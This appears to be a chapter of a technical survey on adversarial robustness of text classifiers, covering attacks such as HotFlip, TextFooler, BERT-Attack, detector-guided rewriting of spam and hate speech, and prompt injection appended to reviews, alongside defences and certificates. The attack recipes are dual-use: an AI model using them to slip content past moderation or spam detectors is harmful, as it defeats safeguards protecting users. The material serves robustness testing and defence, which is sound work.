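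Running the purifier only on clips that a fast detector flags would save computation, but an attacker who evades the detector would also avoid the purifier. For most live systems, adversarial training is the practical place to start because it adds no delay. A moderation service for uploaded files can use a slower defence, but it also has to handle adversarial borders. Jiang and colleagues tested VideoPure only against attacks with ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets, so the service should train its classifier on videos with adversarial borders whether or not it adds a purifier.

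## Testing a text classifier

Like a video classifier, a text classifier gives each input one label, so an attacker has to change only one prediction. But the changed prediction is an error only if the original label is still correct for the altered text. Many published success rates are too high because the testers did not check this properly.

### Ranking edits instead of following the gradient

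A PGD step on text usually ends at numbers that match no character or word, but the gradient can still help an attacker choose among real edits. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, write each character as a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and the rest are 0. The gradient of the loss L then contains a number for every possible character at every position. Replacing character a with character b switches off the entry for a and switches on the entry for b, so the loss rises by about

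∂L/∂x(b) − ∂L/∂x(a)

Suppose the gradient of the loss at the last letter of "mood" is 0.3 for "d", 0.9 for "n" and 2.1 for "P". Changing the letter to "n" should raise the loss by about 0.6 and changing it to "P" by about 1.8, so the attacker tries "mooP". A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character replacements, and one gradient computation ranks them all.

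The ranking is approximate because the formula treats a complete swap as a tiny step. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each edit and uses a beam search, which keeps several promising versions of the text. An attacker who can't compute gradients can delete each word in turn, measure how far the model's confidence falls, and start by changing the words whose removal lowers it most.

### Characters, words and sentences

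*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) sorts attacks by the size of the unit they change. Character-level attacks insert, delete, swap or replace single characters. A person can easily read "terrib1e", but a model may split it into pieces that were rare in its training data. Word-level attacks make the same kinds of changes to whole words, usually by substituting synonyms. Sentence-level attacks paraphrase the text, or add or remove sentences.

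Each level of attack needs its own limit on how much the text may change. For character edits, a tester can limit the edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. For word swaps, testers usually limit the share of words changed. Neither limit suits paraphrases, because a good paraphrase may change most of the words and keep the meaning.

Some attacks use the same precomputed phrase on many texts. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, a 2020 survey, describes these "universal triggers", which made sentiment classifiers produce errors the attacker had chosen. The attacker finds the phrases by studying a trained model rather than planting them during training.

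### The four parts of a word-substitution attack

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that researchers should describe an attack's parts separately. They use TextAttack, a Python framework in which a tester can combine parts from different attacks. A word-substitution attack has four:

- a goal, such as causing any wrong label or one particular label;
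- a set of permitted changes, such as replacing a word with one of its ten nearest synonyms (the same synonym sets are the basis of certificates for text);
- constraints that reject changes which alter the meaning or break the grammar;
- a search method, which decides what to try and in what order.

The constraints depend on the attacker's goal. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar. People who download a pirated document don't mind that the uploader altered it, as long as they can still read it. A change that preserves the meaning can still change the correct label. Morris and colleagues point out that replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves the meaning but should change the output of a model that separates modern from early modern English.

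The film review "The film is a warm and funny story about two brothers who restore an old boat over one long summer." has 20 words. If every word has ten synonyms, an attacker has eleven choices at each position, including the original word. That gives 11²⁰ variants, or about 7 × 10²⁰. Checking them all at a million per second would take more than 21 million years.

A greedy search needs far fewer queries. Suppose a classifier rates the review as 94% positive. The attacker deletes each word in turn and finds that removing "funny" lowers the score most, followed by "warm" and then "story". The attacker then tries synonyms of "funny". "Laughable" would make the model classify the review as negative, but a human reader would also judge it negative, so the attacker has to reject the word for changing the meaning. Among the remaining synonyms, "comic" lowers the score most, to 82%, and the attacker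 keeps it.

The grammar check rejects "affectionate" as a replacement for "warm" because the sentence would contain "a affectionate". "Tender" passes and lowers the score to 61%. Replacing "story" with "yarn" lowers it to 46%, which changes the label to "negative". The review now describes "a tender and comic yarn" about the two brothers, which is still praise, so this is a valid adversarial example.

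The search used one query for the original, 20 for the deletions and at most 30 for the synonyms. Even trying synonyms for every word would have brought the total to only about 220. However, a greedy search never reconsiders a choice, so it can miss changes that work only in combination. Morris and colleagues compared greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines many candidate texts. Under the same loose constraints, the genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of short film reviews and the greedy search on 91.1%, but the genetic algorithm needed an average of 3,226 queries per review, compared with 77 for the greedy search.

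### HotFlip, TextFooler and BERT-Attack

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level network that sorted articles from the AG News dataset into four topics. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, reducing the network's accuracy from about 92% to under 2%. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the prediction from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

They also tried a word-level version of the attack on a sentiment classifier. The attack could replace a word only with a close synonym of the same part of speech, and could not change common words such as "the". Under these rules, changing one or two words fooled the classifier on only 2% of the sentences. Later word-level attacks reported much higher success rates, partly because they allowed more changes and looser synonyms.

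The best known of them is TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019). Its main target was BERT, a language model trained to predict hidden words and then fine-tuned for a task. TextFooler follows the greedy procedure above, with up to 50 synonyms per word. Each synonym must be the same part of speech as the original word. TextFooler also compares the whole sentence before and after the change, using a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. If several synonyms change the label, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

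BERT-Attack, from 2020, uses a BERT model to suggest replacements that fit the surrounding sentence. This produces more fluent text than a fixed synonym list, but a replacement can fit the sentence and still change its meaning, as when "dull" replaces "good" in "the film was good".

The table shows the accuracy of fine-tuned BERT models in per cent, then the share of words changed and the average number of queries. The TextFooler results come from Jin and colleagues. The BERT-Attack results are the ones Waghela, Sen and colleagues (2025) list in *Adversarial Text Generation with Dynamic Contextual Perturbation*.

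| Dataset and average length | Clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR, short film reviews, 20 words | 86.0 | 11.5 / 16.7% / 166 | – |
| AG News, 43 words | 94.2 | 12.5 / 22.0% / 357 | 10.6 / 15.4% / 213 |
| Yelp, business reviews, 152 words | 97.0 (95.6 for BERT-Attack) | 6.6 / 13.9% / 827 | 5.1 / 4.1% / 273 |
| IMDB, long film reviews, 215 words | 90.9 | 13.6 / 6.1% / 1,134 | 11.4 / 4.4% / 454 |
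| Fake News, 885 words | 97.8 | 19.3 / 11.7% / 4,403 | 15.5 / 1.1% / 1,558 |

Waghela and colleagues report still stronger results for their own attack, which reduced accuracy on IMDB to 7.4% while changing 2.7% of the words. These figures suggest that BERT hardly works under attack, but that conclusion depends on how many of the altered texts still deserve their original labels.

### Does the altered text keep its meaning?

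Morris and colleagues asked people to rate how far they agreed that an altered text kept the meaning of the original, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They required an average of at least 4. TextFooler's texts scored 3.28, and those from an older genetic attack scored 2.70. According to a grammar checker, 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's had more errors than the originals. People asked to say whether a short review was real or computer-altered were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

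Some attacks plainly should not have been counted as successes. In one positive review, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT then labelled the review negative, and most readers would probably agree with that label.

Jin and colleagues had also run a human evaluation and concluded that their texts kept their meaning and were acceptably grammatical. The disagreement may arise partly because they asked whether the two sentences were similar. People may well call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if one of those words reverses the verdict.

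Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's constraints until people agreed, on average, that the altered text kept its meaning. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between a word and its replacement and to 0.98 between the original and altered sentences, where 1 means identical. They also rejected any change that added a grammatical error, but kept the same search method. The table shows the results for attacks on BERT.

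| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), original | Tightened | Attack success, original | Tightened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

A success rate of 10.6% lowers a model's accuracy from 86% to about 77%, whereas the original rate lowers it to about 12%. Nearly all the difference comes from the limits on similarity. On MR, the success rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9% without the limit on word similarity, to 28.7% without the limit on sentence similarity, and to only 11.6% without the grammar check.

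The low figures don't prove that BERT is robust, because strict similarity limits also reject some valid changes, and an attack that rewrites whole sentences could find valid examples that word swaps miss. The share of texts with a valid word-swap attack probably lies between the two sets of results. But the comparison shows that a success rate means little unless the tester reports the constraints. Even TextFooler's original limit is uncertain, since Jin and colleagues give the minimum word similarity as 0.7 and Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.

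Character edits seem to damage the meaning less. When Ebrahimi and colleagues asked crowd workers to label news articles, their median accuracy was 87.5% on clean articles and 85.7% on articles altered by HotFlip. Grammatical mistakes fall in between. In *On the Robustness of Language Encoders against Grammatical Errors* (2020), two of the researchers labelled 100 film-review sentences with such mistakes added, and each gave 88% of them the same label as the original.

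Recent attacks can still alter a text so much that its original label no longer fits. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) presents a synonym attack that uses only the classifier's predicted label. With 50 queries per text, it succeeded against BERT on 90.7% of MR reviews. However, GPT-4o gave the original label to only 66.2% of the altered reviews, compared with 91.5% of unaltered ones. Counting only the altered reviews that kept their label would reduce the attack's success rate to about 60%. GPT-4o also judged only 38% of the altered reviews fully understandable.

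Ten volunteers also labelled altered reviews, produced with 100 queries for MR and 700 for IMDB. They gave the original label 70% of the time on MR and 91% on IMDB. Guo and colleagues say this confirms that the attack preserves meaning. That seems fair for the long IMDB reviews, where the attack changed only about 4% of the words. For the short MR reviews, 70% is not very good, since guessing would give 50%.

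A tester should have people label the altered texts without seeing the originals, and should mix in unaltered texts to measure ordinary disagreement. The tester can separately ask whether the meaning has changed. *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2022) recommends reporting a "real" success rate, which counts only texts that fool the model and keep their meaning according to human readers. If that rate is far below the ordinary success rate, much of the attack's apparent success comes from texts whose meaning changed.

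### Arabic models

Most of these tests use English, and other languages allow different edits. Alajmi and colleagues attacked five models that classify Arabic tweets as positive or negative. Arabic writers usually leave out diacritics, the small marks for short vowels, so one attack added them. A second replaced letters with lookalikes that differ by a dot. A third swapped conjunctions for others of similar meaning, and a fourth paraphrased the whole tweet. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

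| Model | Clean | Diacritics | Lookalike letters | Conjunctions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94 | 2 | 0 | 36 | 14 |
| MARBERT | 99 | 94 | 86 | 97.5 | 14 |
| CaMeLBERT | 95 | 15 | 17 | 73.5 | 22 |
| mBERT | 87 | 45 | 48 | 83 | 28 |
| XLM-T | 94 | 65 | 73 | 55 | 11 |

AraBERT's training text was mainly formal Arabic, while MARBERT's included dialects and untidy tweets with mixed scripts, which may explain why MARBERT handles unusual characters much better. The fine-tuning data contained no diacritics, so the diacritics column partly measures how each model handles unfamiliar input. MARBERT lost 85 percentage points under paraphrasing, more than any other model, though a tester who tried only the first three attacks would have called it robust.

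The paraphrasing results need some caution, however. A summarisation model wrote the paraphrases, and a summary can leave out the words that carried the sentiment. Alajmi and colleagues say the paraphrases preserve the meaning, citing an average similarity score of 61%. The score depends on the angle between the lists of numbers that represent the two sentences, and even lists at right angles, which have nothing in common, would score 50%. A score of 61% corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees, so many of the paraphrases may differ greatly in meaning from the originals. Changing diacritics or dots can turn one Arabic word into another, so Arabic readers should check those texts too.

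### Language models as classifiers

Many developers now build a classifier by giving a general language model an instruction such as "Is this review positive or negative?" The model often returns only a word, without a confidence score to guide an attack. *Confidence Elicitation* (Formento, Foo and Ng, 2025) asks the model how confident it is and uses its answer to guide the attack. Changing at most five words reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy on film-review sentences from 90.6% to 72.7%, and Mistral-7B's from 87.9% to 71.8%.

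Validity remains a problem. In their own example, the attack turned "a refreshingly serious look at young women" into "a blithely serious heed at young women", which passed the automatic similarity check but is not normal English.

Two 2026 studies each ran the same attack on BERT and on larger models. The table shows success rates as percentages. Guo and colleagues allowed 50 queries for each MR review and 200 for each Yelp review. In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prepared altered texts using other models, changed at most about 15% of the words, and counted a success if any of ten versions worked.

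| Test | BERT | Open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters | OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, MR | 90.7 | 89.6 (Llama 2), 96.6 (Vicuna) | 71.7 (a GPT-4o mini variant) |
| Guo and colleagues, Yelp | 97.1 | 63.1 (Llama 2), 74.7 (Vicuna) | 50.7 (a GPT-4o mini variant) |
| Liu and colleagues, AG News | 58.8 | 38.7 (Llama 3), 41.6 (Mistral) | 32.3 (GPT-3.5) |
| Liu and colleagues, Yelp | 93.0 | 65.0 (Llama 3), 72.9 (Mistral) | 64.4 (GPT-3.5) |

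The larger models were usually harder to fool, but size may not be the reason. BERT had been fine-tuned on each task, while the larger models followed an instruction. Liu and colleagues also computed their attacks partly on models closely related to BERT, which would make the attacks more likely to succeed against BERT. In a test with 100 Yelp reviews, the same attack succeeded on 64% against Alibaba's commercial sentiment service and 75% against Google's.

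The instruction and the scoring method are part of the classifier. Formento and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 61.6% for Llama-3-8B on AG News, while Liu and colleagues measured 81.6%. A tester should therefore use the deployed system's exact instruction.

A large model can look robust when it is tested only with weak attacks. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B as detectors of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. Fixed edits, such as typos, synonym swaps and unguided paraphrases, succeeded at most about 1% of the time. Rewriting guided by the detector's answers succeeded against GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of texts, depending on the dataset.

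Those rates also depend on an automatic check, in which a language model judged whether the new text matched the old one. When Sultana and colleagues read some of the spam results for Llama-3-70B, they found that a simpler version of their attack often produced much shorter texts with only fragments of the original message. The checker still scored these as very similar, so it can't replace a human check that a spam email's offer has survived.

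Altered text is a problem beyond classification as well, since attackers also use it against the safeguards of chat models.

### Are larger models harder to fool?

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) provide the best evidence on how model size affects robustness in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, because they compared models from the same family, all fine-tuned in the same way. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters, and their Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion. The main attack added ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of the text, using gradients to choose them, much as HotFlip does for characters. The researchers checked a sample by hand to confirm that the additions left the correct label unchanged.

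On IMDB, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference in a task of comparing the lengths of two words. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB but not on spam. For every model size, the success rate rose steadily as the attacker used more computing time, so a tester should report how long the attack ran.

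A newer model can be easier to fool than an older one. *Semantics as a Shield* (2025) tested sentiment classification by adding a prompt injection, text meant to steer the model's answer, to the end of reviews. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 90.5% to 85.0%, while the newer GPT-5's fell from 93.0% to 47.5%. This attack exploits the way a model follows instructions, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 is worse at handling synonyms or typos. But an owner who replaces the model behind a classifier should repeat all the tests, even if the new model is more accurate on ordinary text.

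## Defending a text classifier

Most defences for text classifiers deal with word swaps. Typos such as "mooP" are easier to defend against because a spelling checker can often correct them before the text reaches the classifier. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) gives this as a reason to concentrate on word swaps, and adds that paraphrases usually fail to keep the meaning. But a careful spammer can still paraphrase well, so paraphrasing matters in practice even though most of the results below don't cover it.

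### Training on altered text or altered embeddings

The simplest defence is to add altered copies of the training texts, with their original labels, to the training data. Random alterations give only limited protection. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) added four randomly reworded copies of each IMDB film review when training a convolutional network (CNN). Accuracy under a genetic attack rose from 7.9% to 35.2%. The paper's substitution rules allow 10³¹ rewordings of the median review, so four copies cover almost none of them.

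Copies made by a real attack are more useful but slow to produce. In *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that adding more of them helped little once the training set was four or five times its original size.

Adversarial training on embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model, avoids the search for words. The trainer runs PGD on those numbers:

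δₜ₊₁ = Π(δₜ + α · g/‖g‖)

Here δ is the change to the embeddings, g is the gradient of the loss, and α and Π are the step length and projection, as for images. The trainer never turns the changed embeddings back into words, but the model learns to give the same label throughout a region around each text, and some real synonyms should lie inside that region. The method needs no list of synonyms.

*Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) found that the usual budget was far too small. Raising ε from 0.01 to 1 increased the accuracy of a PGD-trained BERT under the TextFooler attack from 21.8% to 45.2%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 95%. At ε = 1 the projection has no effect, because t steps of length α move the embeddings at most tα, which is within the budget. Li and colleagues therefore dropped the projection and let the number of steps set the limit. They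 applied this change to FreeLB, an existing method of embedding training, and called the result FreeLB++. It takes 30 steps on AG News articles and 10 on IMDB reviews. Robustness fell with more than 30 steps, possibly because the altered embeddings no longer resembled the original text.

### How the ranking depends on the attacker

Li and colleagues compared eleven defences for BERT under the same attacks. The attacker could try up to 50 synonyms per word and change up to 30% of the words in an AG News article or 10% of those in an IMDB review, which is much longer. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the defences. SAFER and random masking, which also come with certificates, classify many randomly altered copies of a text and combine the results.

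| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Training on attacked text | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD on embeddings | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |
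| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| Random masking | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |

Embedding training slightly improved clean accuracy, whereas adversarial training on images usually lowers it. FreeLB++ did best in three of the four attack columns, but under BERT-Attack on AG News six of the other ten defences beat it. Even in its best result, almost half of the texts were misclassified. The original label may no longer be correct for some of those texts, since the attacks only had to keep a sentence similarity of 0.84, well below the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues chose.

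The ranking also depends on whether the defender knows the attacker's synonyms. SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, and Li and colleagues gave it a different list from the attacker's. With the attacker's list, its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 31.8% to 46.6%, which would have moved it from joint fifth place to second. Two other defences that use synonym lists gained 11 and 16 percentage points when given the attacker's list. A real attacker can use any thesaurus, so the lower figures are the better basis for planning. The result for training on attacked text also overstates how well that defence would work in practice, because it has to know the attack method in advance.

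Each attack could make at most 50 queries per word, or about 2,200 for an average AG News article. The greedy attacks used far fewer on average, but the limit hinders genetic search, which did poorly under it and which Li and colleagues left out. They did not vary the limit, though a lower one would probably change the ranking. TextFooler needed an average of 583 queries per article against random masking and 317 against plain BERT, so a limit of 400 would cut short many more attacks on random masking than on plain BERT.

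The output an attacker sees after each query matters even more. SAFER can average the scores of its altered copies or count their votes. Counting votes raised its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News from 31.8% to 78.6%. If nearly every copy votes the same way, a single swap often leaves the reported score unchanged, and a greedy attacker gives up on that word. Li and colleagues doubt that counting votes allows a fair comparison and recommend testing with averaged scores. Guo and colleagues have since shown that an attack can succeed using only the predicted label, so hiding the scores mostly just delays attackers.

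### Removing the dominant direction

BERT's embeddings for the words of a text tend to share one strong direction. Wang and colleagues suspected that attackers exploit this imbalance, and built a module called PuRe that removes the direction from each text separately:

X ← X − (Xv)vᵀ

X has one row for each token, and v is a unit vector along the dominant direction, or top principal component. Suppose three tokens have the embeddings (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). The dominant direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), so only the differences between the tokens remain. The model then combines the tokens into one representation of the text, and training proceeds as usual, without adversarial examples.

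On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, PuRe lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 92.1% to 90.9% and raised its accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 6.3% to 30.4%. Training with PGD on embeddings reached only 12.6% in the same test. PuRe also takes much less compute to train, but the resulting model is not robust because it still misclassifies more than two thirds of attacked sentences.

The benefit was much smaller for Qwen2.5, a generative language model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned as a classifier. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 5.7% to 9.1%, and accuracy under two other attacks did not improve. Removing the top three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%, but removing five lowered clean accuracy to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues think that larger generative models spread the relevant information over several directions. All their attacks worked by querying the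 model. An attacker with a copy of the model could also compute gradients through the subtraction, and an owner should test that attack before relying on PuRe.

### Detecting replaced words

One way to detect an altered text is to remove the words that matter most to the prediction and see whether the label changes. However, the defender's ranking of important words may differ from the attacker's, because the attacker chose words that mattered to the original label and the defender sees only the new, wrong one.

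Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, look for words that seem out of place instead. They use part of ELECTRA, a language model that learned by spotting words that another model had replaced. This part, called the discriminator, gives each word a probability of being a replacement. RTD-Guard masks the most suspicious words, runs the classifier on the text before and after masking, and computes

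S = (f(x) − f(xᵐ))²

where f(x) is the classifier's confidence in its original prediction and f(xᵐ) is its confidence in the same label after masking. If S exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

After three word swaps, the classifier called the film review from the previous section negative with 54% confidence. If masking those three words lowered the confidence from 54% to 15%, S would be 0.15. If masking three words of the original review lowered the confidence from 94% to 90%, S would be 0.0016. A threshold between these values would separate the altered review from the original.

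RTD-Guard needs two queries per text, whereas some earlier detectors need at least one per word, and it needs no adversarial examples for training. Zhu and colleagues report that it outperformed existing detectors against four word-swap attacks. Their threat model does not include an attacker who also tries to fool the detector. The discriminator is public, so such an attacker could run it on every candidate text and discard any synonym it flags. Clean texts can also cause false alarms, particularly short ones, where masking one word can remove the only evidence for the correct label, such as "dull" in "a dull film".

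### Interval bounds over synonyms

None of these defences rules out a stronger attack. Jia and colleagues trained the first classifiers with a proof of robustness that covers every combination of permitted synonyms. Giving all synonyms the same embedding is not a workable way to get such a proof, because synonym lists form chains that connect words with different meanings. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its neighbours, and those to their neighbours, 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary ended up in one group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

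Interval bound propagation keeps the embeddings separate. For each number in a word's embedding, it finds the lowest and highest values among the word and its permitted synonyms. These ranges form a box that contains all the synonyms. It then works out the range of every value in the next layer, and continues until it has a range for the output. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight.

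Suppose "funny" has the embedding (0.8, 0.3), "comic" has (0.6, 0.1) and "amusing" has (0.9, 0.5). The box containing them spans 0.6 to 0.9 in the first number and 0.1 to 0.5 in the second. If the word adds 2a − b to the positive score, where a and b are its two numbers, the lowest value in the box is 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. The lowest value for an actual word is 1.1, for "comic". The bound is lower because the box also contains the point (0.6, 0.5), which matches none of the words. If the rest of the review contributes −0.9 and a total above zero means "positive", every synonym keeps the review positive, but the method cannot prove it.

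This slack accumulates from layer to layer, so bounds on an ordinary network are nearly useless. The remedy is to train the network to have tight bounds, by minimising

(1 − κ) · L + κ · U

where L is the usual loss, U is the upper bound on the loss over all permitted rewordings, and κ sets the balance. Training starts with small boxes and gradually expands them. The network also learns to rearrange the embeddings so that synonyms fit into tighter boxes. Without that step, Jia and colleagues could not certify more than 52.2% of reviews in their development data.

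On IMDB, their CNN had a certified accuracy of 74.2%, meaning that it provably classifies this share of reviews correctly under every permitted rewording. A genetic attack left 75.0% correct, so the true worst-case accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0%. The network trained on random rewordings had a certified accuracy of only 0.3%. Certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours. The method lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. LSTMs did worse, with 63.0% certified, probably because slack in the bounds builds up as they read word by word. The method is also hard to apply to large models such as BERT.

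### Random synonym substitution

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies any classifier, including BERT, by adapting randomised smoothing to words. It replaces every word in each copy of the text with a random member of that word's replacement set, instead of adding noise. Each set holds up to 100 related words, including the word itself.

If the attacker replaces a word with a synonym, the defence draws from the synonym's replacement set instead. When the two sets are identical, the swap has no effect on the vote. Otherwise the effect depends on how much they overlap. Let q(x) be the smallest share of the replacement set of word x that it has in common with the set of any permitted synonym. Multiplying these shares over all the words the attacker may change gives a bound on how far any class's share of the vote can move:

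Q = 1 − Π q(xᵢ)

Π means a product. The label is safe if the winner leads the runner-up by more than 2Q, because the attacker may lower the winner's share by Q and raise the runner-up's by Q. With ten changeable words and an overlap of 99% for each, Q is about 0.10 and a lead of 20 percentage points is enough. With an overlap of 95%, Q is 0.40 and the lead must exceed 80 points.

In SAFER, larger replacement sets overlap more but damage the text. With a CNN on IMDB, sets of up to 20 words gave 65.6% certified accuracy and 88.5% clean accuracy, sets of up to 100 gave 81.2% and 88.1%, and sets of up to 1,000 gave 65.1% and 67.5%. With BERT, certified accuracy reached 87.4%. When Ye and colleagues tested interval bounds with a CNN on Ye and colleagues' synonym list, certified accuracy was 79.7%. On Amazon product reviews, SAFER certified only 24.9% and interval bounds 14.0%, so the IMDB results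 may not carry over to other data.

### Random masking

RanMASK, introduced in 2021, hides most of the words in each copy of the input instead of replacing them. Its robustness proof doesn't need a synonym list, because a changed word can affect only the copies in which it is visible.

Suppose the defence keeps two words out of 20 in each copy. Of the 190 possible pairs, 19 include any given word, so if the attacker changes one word, the probability that a copy shows it is 19/190, or 0.10. In the worst case, every copy that shows the changed word switches from the winning class to the same rival. A class with more than 60% of the vote still has more than half afterwards, so it wins whatever the new word is. If the attacker changes two words, 153 pairs avoid both. The probability that a copy shows at least one is then 37/190, or 0.195, which raises the threshold to 69.5%. For five changed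 words, the threshold is 94.7%. With six, more than half of the pairs contain a changed word, so even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee that the class still wins after the attack.

(As in Gaussian smoothing, the defence has to estimate these shares from a sample of copies.)

The defence has to mask most of the words. If it kept ten of the 20 words, a single changed word would be visible in half of the copies, and no certificate would be possible. Masking 90% of an average AG News article leaves about four words, yet BERT still classified 91.7% of the articles correctly in tests by Li and colleagues. A few words such as "striker" or "shares" can reveal an article's topic. Masking is likely to cause more errors on reviews whose verdict depends on "not" or "but".

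Li and colleagues also tried masking only 5% of the words. With vote counting, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News was 68.6%, higher than the 47.9% with heavy masking. With averaged scores, it was 21.5%, hardly better than undefended BERT's 19.1%. Nearly all of the apparent robustness of light masking therefore came from hiding the scores from the attacker.

### Insertion, deletion and reordering

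The certificates so far cover only attacks that replace words. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extends smoothing to four kinds of edit, each with its own random change. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent for BERT at the lowest noise setting.

| Edit | Random change in each copy | AG News | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | Swap words, choosing close synonyms more often | 92.8 | 93.6 | 89.6 |
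| Reordering | Shuffle words within groups | 95.6 | 94.8 | 92.2 |
| Insertion | Shuffle all words and add Gaussian noise to the embeddings | 93.6 | 94.4 | 90.8 |
| Deletion | Shuffle all words and blank some of them | 94.6 | 93.8 | 91.4 |

These figures seem almost too high, given that undefended BERT classified 93.7%, 94.4% and 91.5% of clean texts correctly. Zhang and colleagues do not state how large an edit the figures cover. Certified accuracy falls as the permitted edit grows, and a certificate for a tiny edit shows little more than that the smoothed model classified the text correctly. The same table lists 82.8% for SAFER with an LSTM on Amazon reviews, far above the 24.9% that Ye and colleagues certified with a CNN when the attacker could change every word.

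For deletion, a certified radius of two means that the attacker can remove any two words without changing the prediction. For insertion, the radius limits the total distance between the inserted embeddings and the ones they displace. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a radius of 2 lets BERT withstand about 53% of insertions drawn from a word's five nearest neighbours, but only 11% of those drawn from its 50 nearest. A spammer who adds a paragraph of unrelated text would far exceed this radius.

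Shuffling all the words makes the model immune to reordering, because every order of the same words produces the same random copies. But the model also cannot distinguish "the critic loved it but the audience hated it" from "the audience loved it but the critic hated it". Topic and overall sentiment rarely depend on such differences, which helps explain the high accuracy.

### The growth-bound method

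Bouri and Saoud limit how strongly a network's output can respond to its input. Their growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input j, a number at least as large as the output's rate of change anywhere in the permitted range. If the inputs change by δ, then output i changes by at most

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|

This bound is a theorem, so if it limited the change in each of two class scores to 0.4, a lead of more than 0.8 would be safe. But Bouri and Saoud do not carry out this check for individual texts. They add the sum of all the entries of M to the training loss, which pushes the network towards smaller responses, and then measure accuracy under attack, so the robustness they report is empirical. For LSTMs they compute M only for the last step in each reading direction, so it does not bound the effect of changing an earlier word.

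They nevertheless describe 84.3% on IMDB as "certified robust accuracy", although their results list the same number as accuracy under one attack, PSO. Under another attack, PWWS, the growth-bound CNN had 76.3% accuracy, close to the 75.9% of a network trained with interval bounds. Its clean accuracy was much higher, however, at 90.2% compared with 81.7%, and each training epoch took less than half as long.

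Bouri and Saoud also report 90.6% for their method with BERT under TextFooler and compare it with 84.4% for Text-CRS. The Text-CRS figure is certified accuracy on texts that had already fooled an undefended model, so the difference does not show which defence is stronger.

### What a certificate for text leaves out

The table shows certified accuracy and accuracy under attack on IMDB, in per cent. Li and colleagues measured the clean and attacked accuracy of SAFER and FreeLB++.

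| Defence | Clean | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, CNN | 81 | 74.2 | 75.0 (genetic attack, same synonym rules) |
| SAFER, BERT | 91.5 | 87.4 | 39.5 (TextFooler, different synonym list) |
| FreeLB++, BERT | 93.2 | None | 45.3 (TextFooler) |
| Growth bound, CNN | 90.2 | None | 76.3 (PWWS) |

Accuracy under attack should never be lower than certified accuracy, but for SAFER it is less than half the certified figure. The proof holds only for synonyms on the defender's list, and TextFooler used others. The test also averaged scores over 16 copies, while the proof concerns votes, so the tested classifier was not exactly the same as the certified one. Ye and colleagues left words outside the list to future work, and suggested adding a placeholder for unknown words to every synonym set as a simple start.

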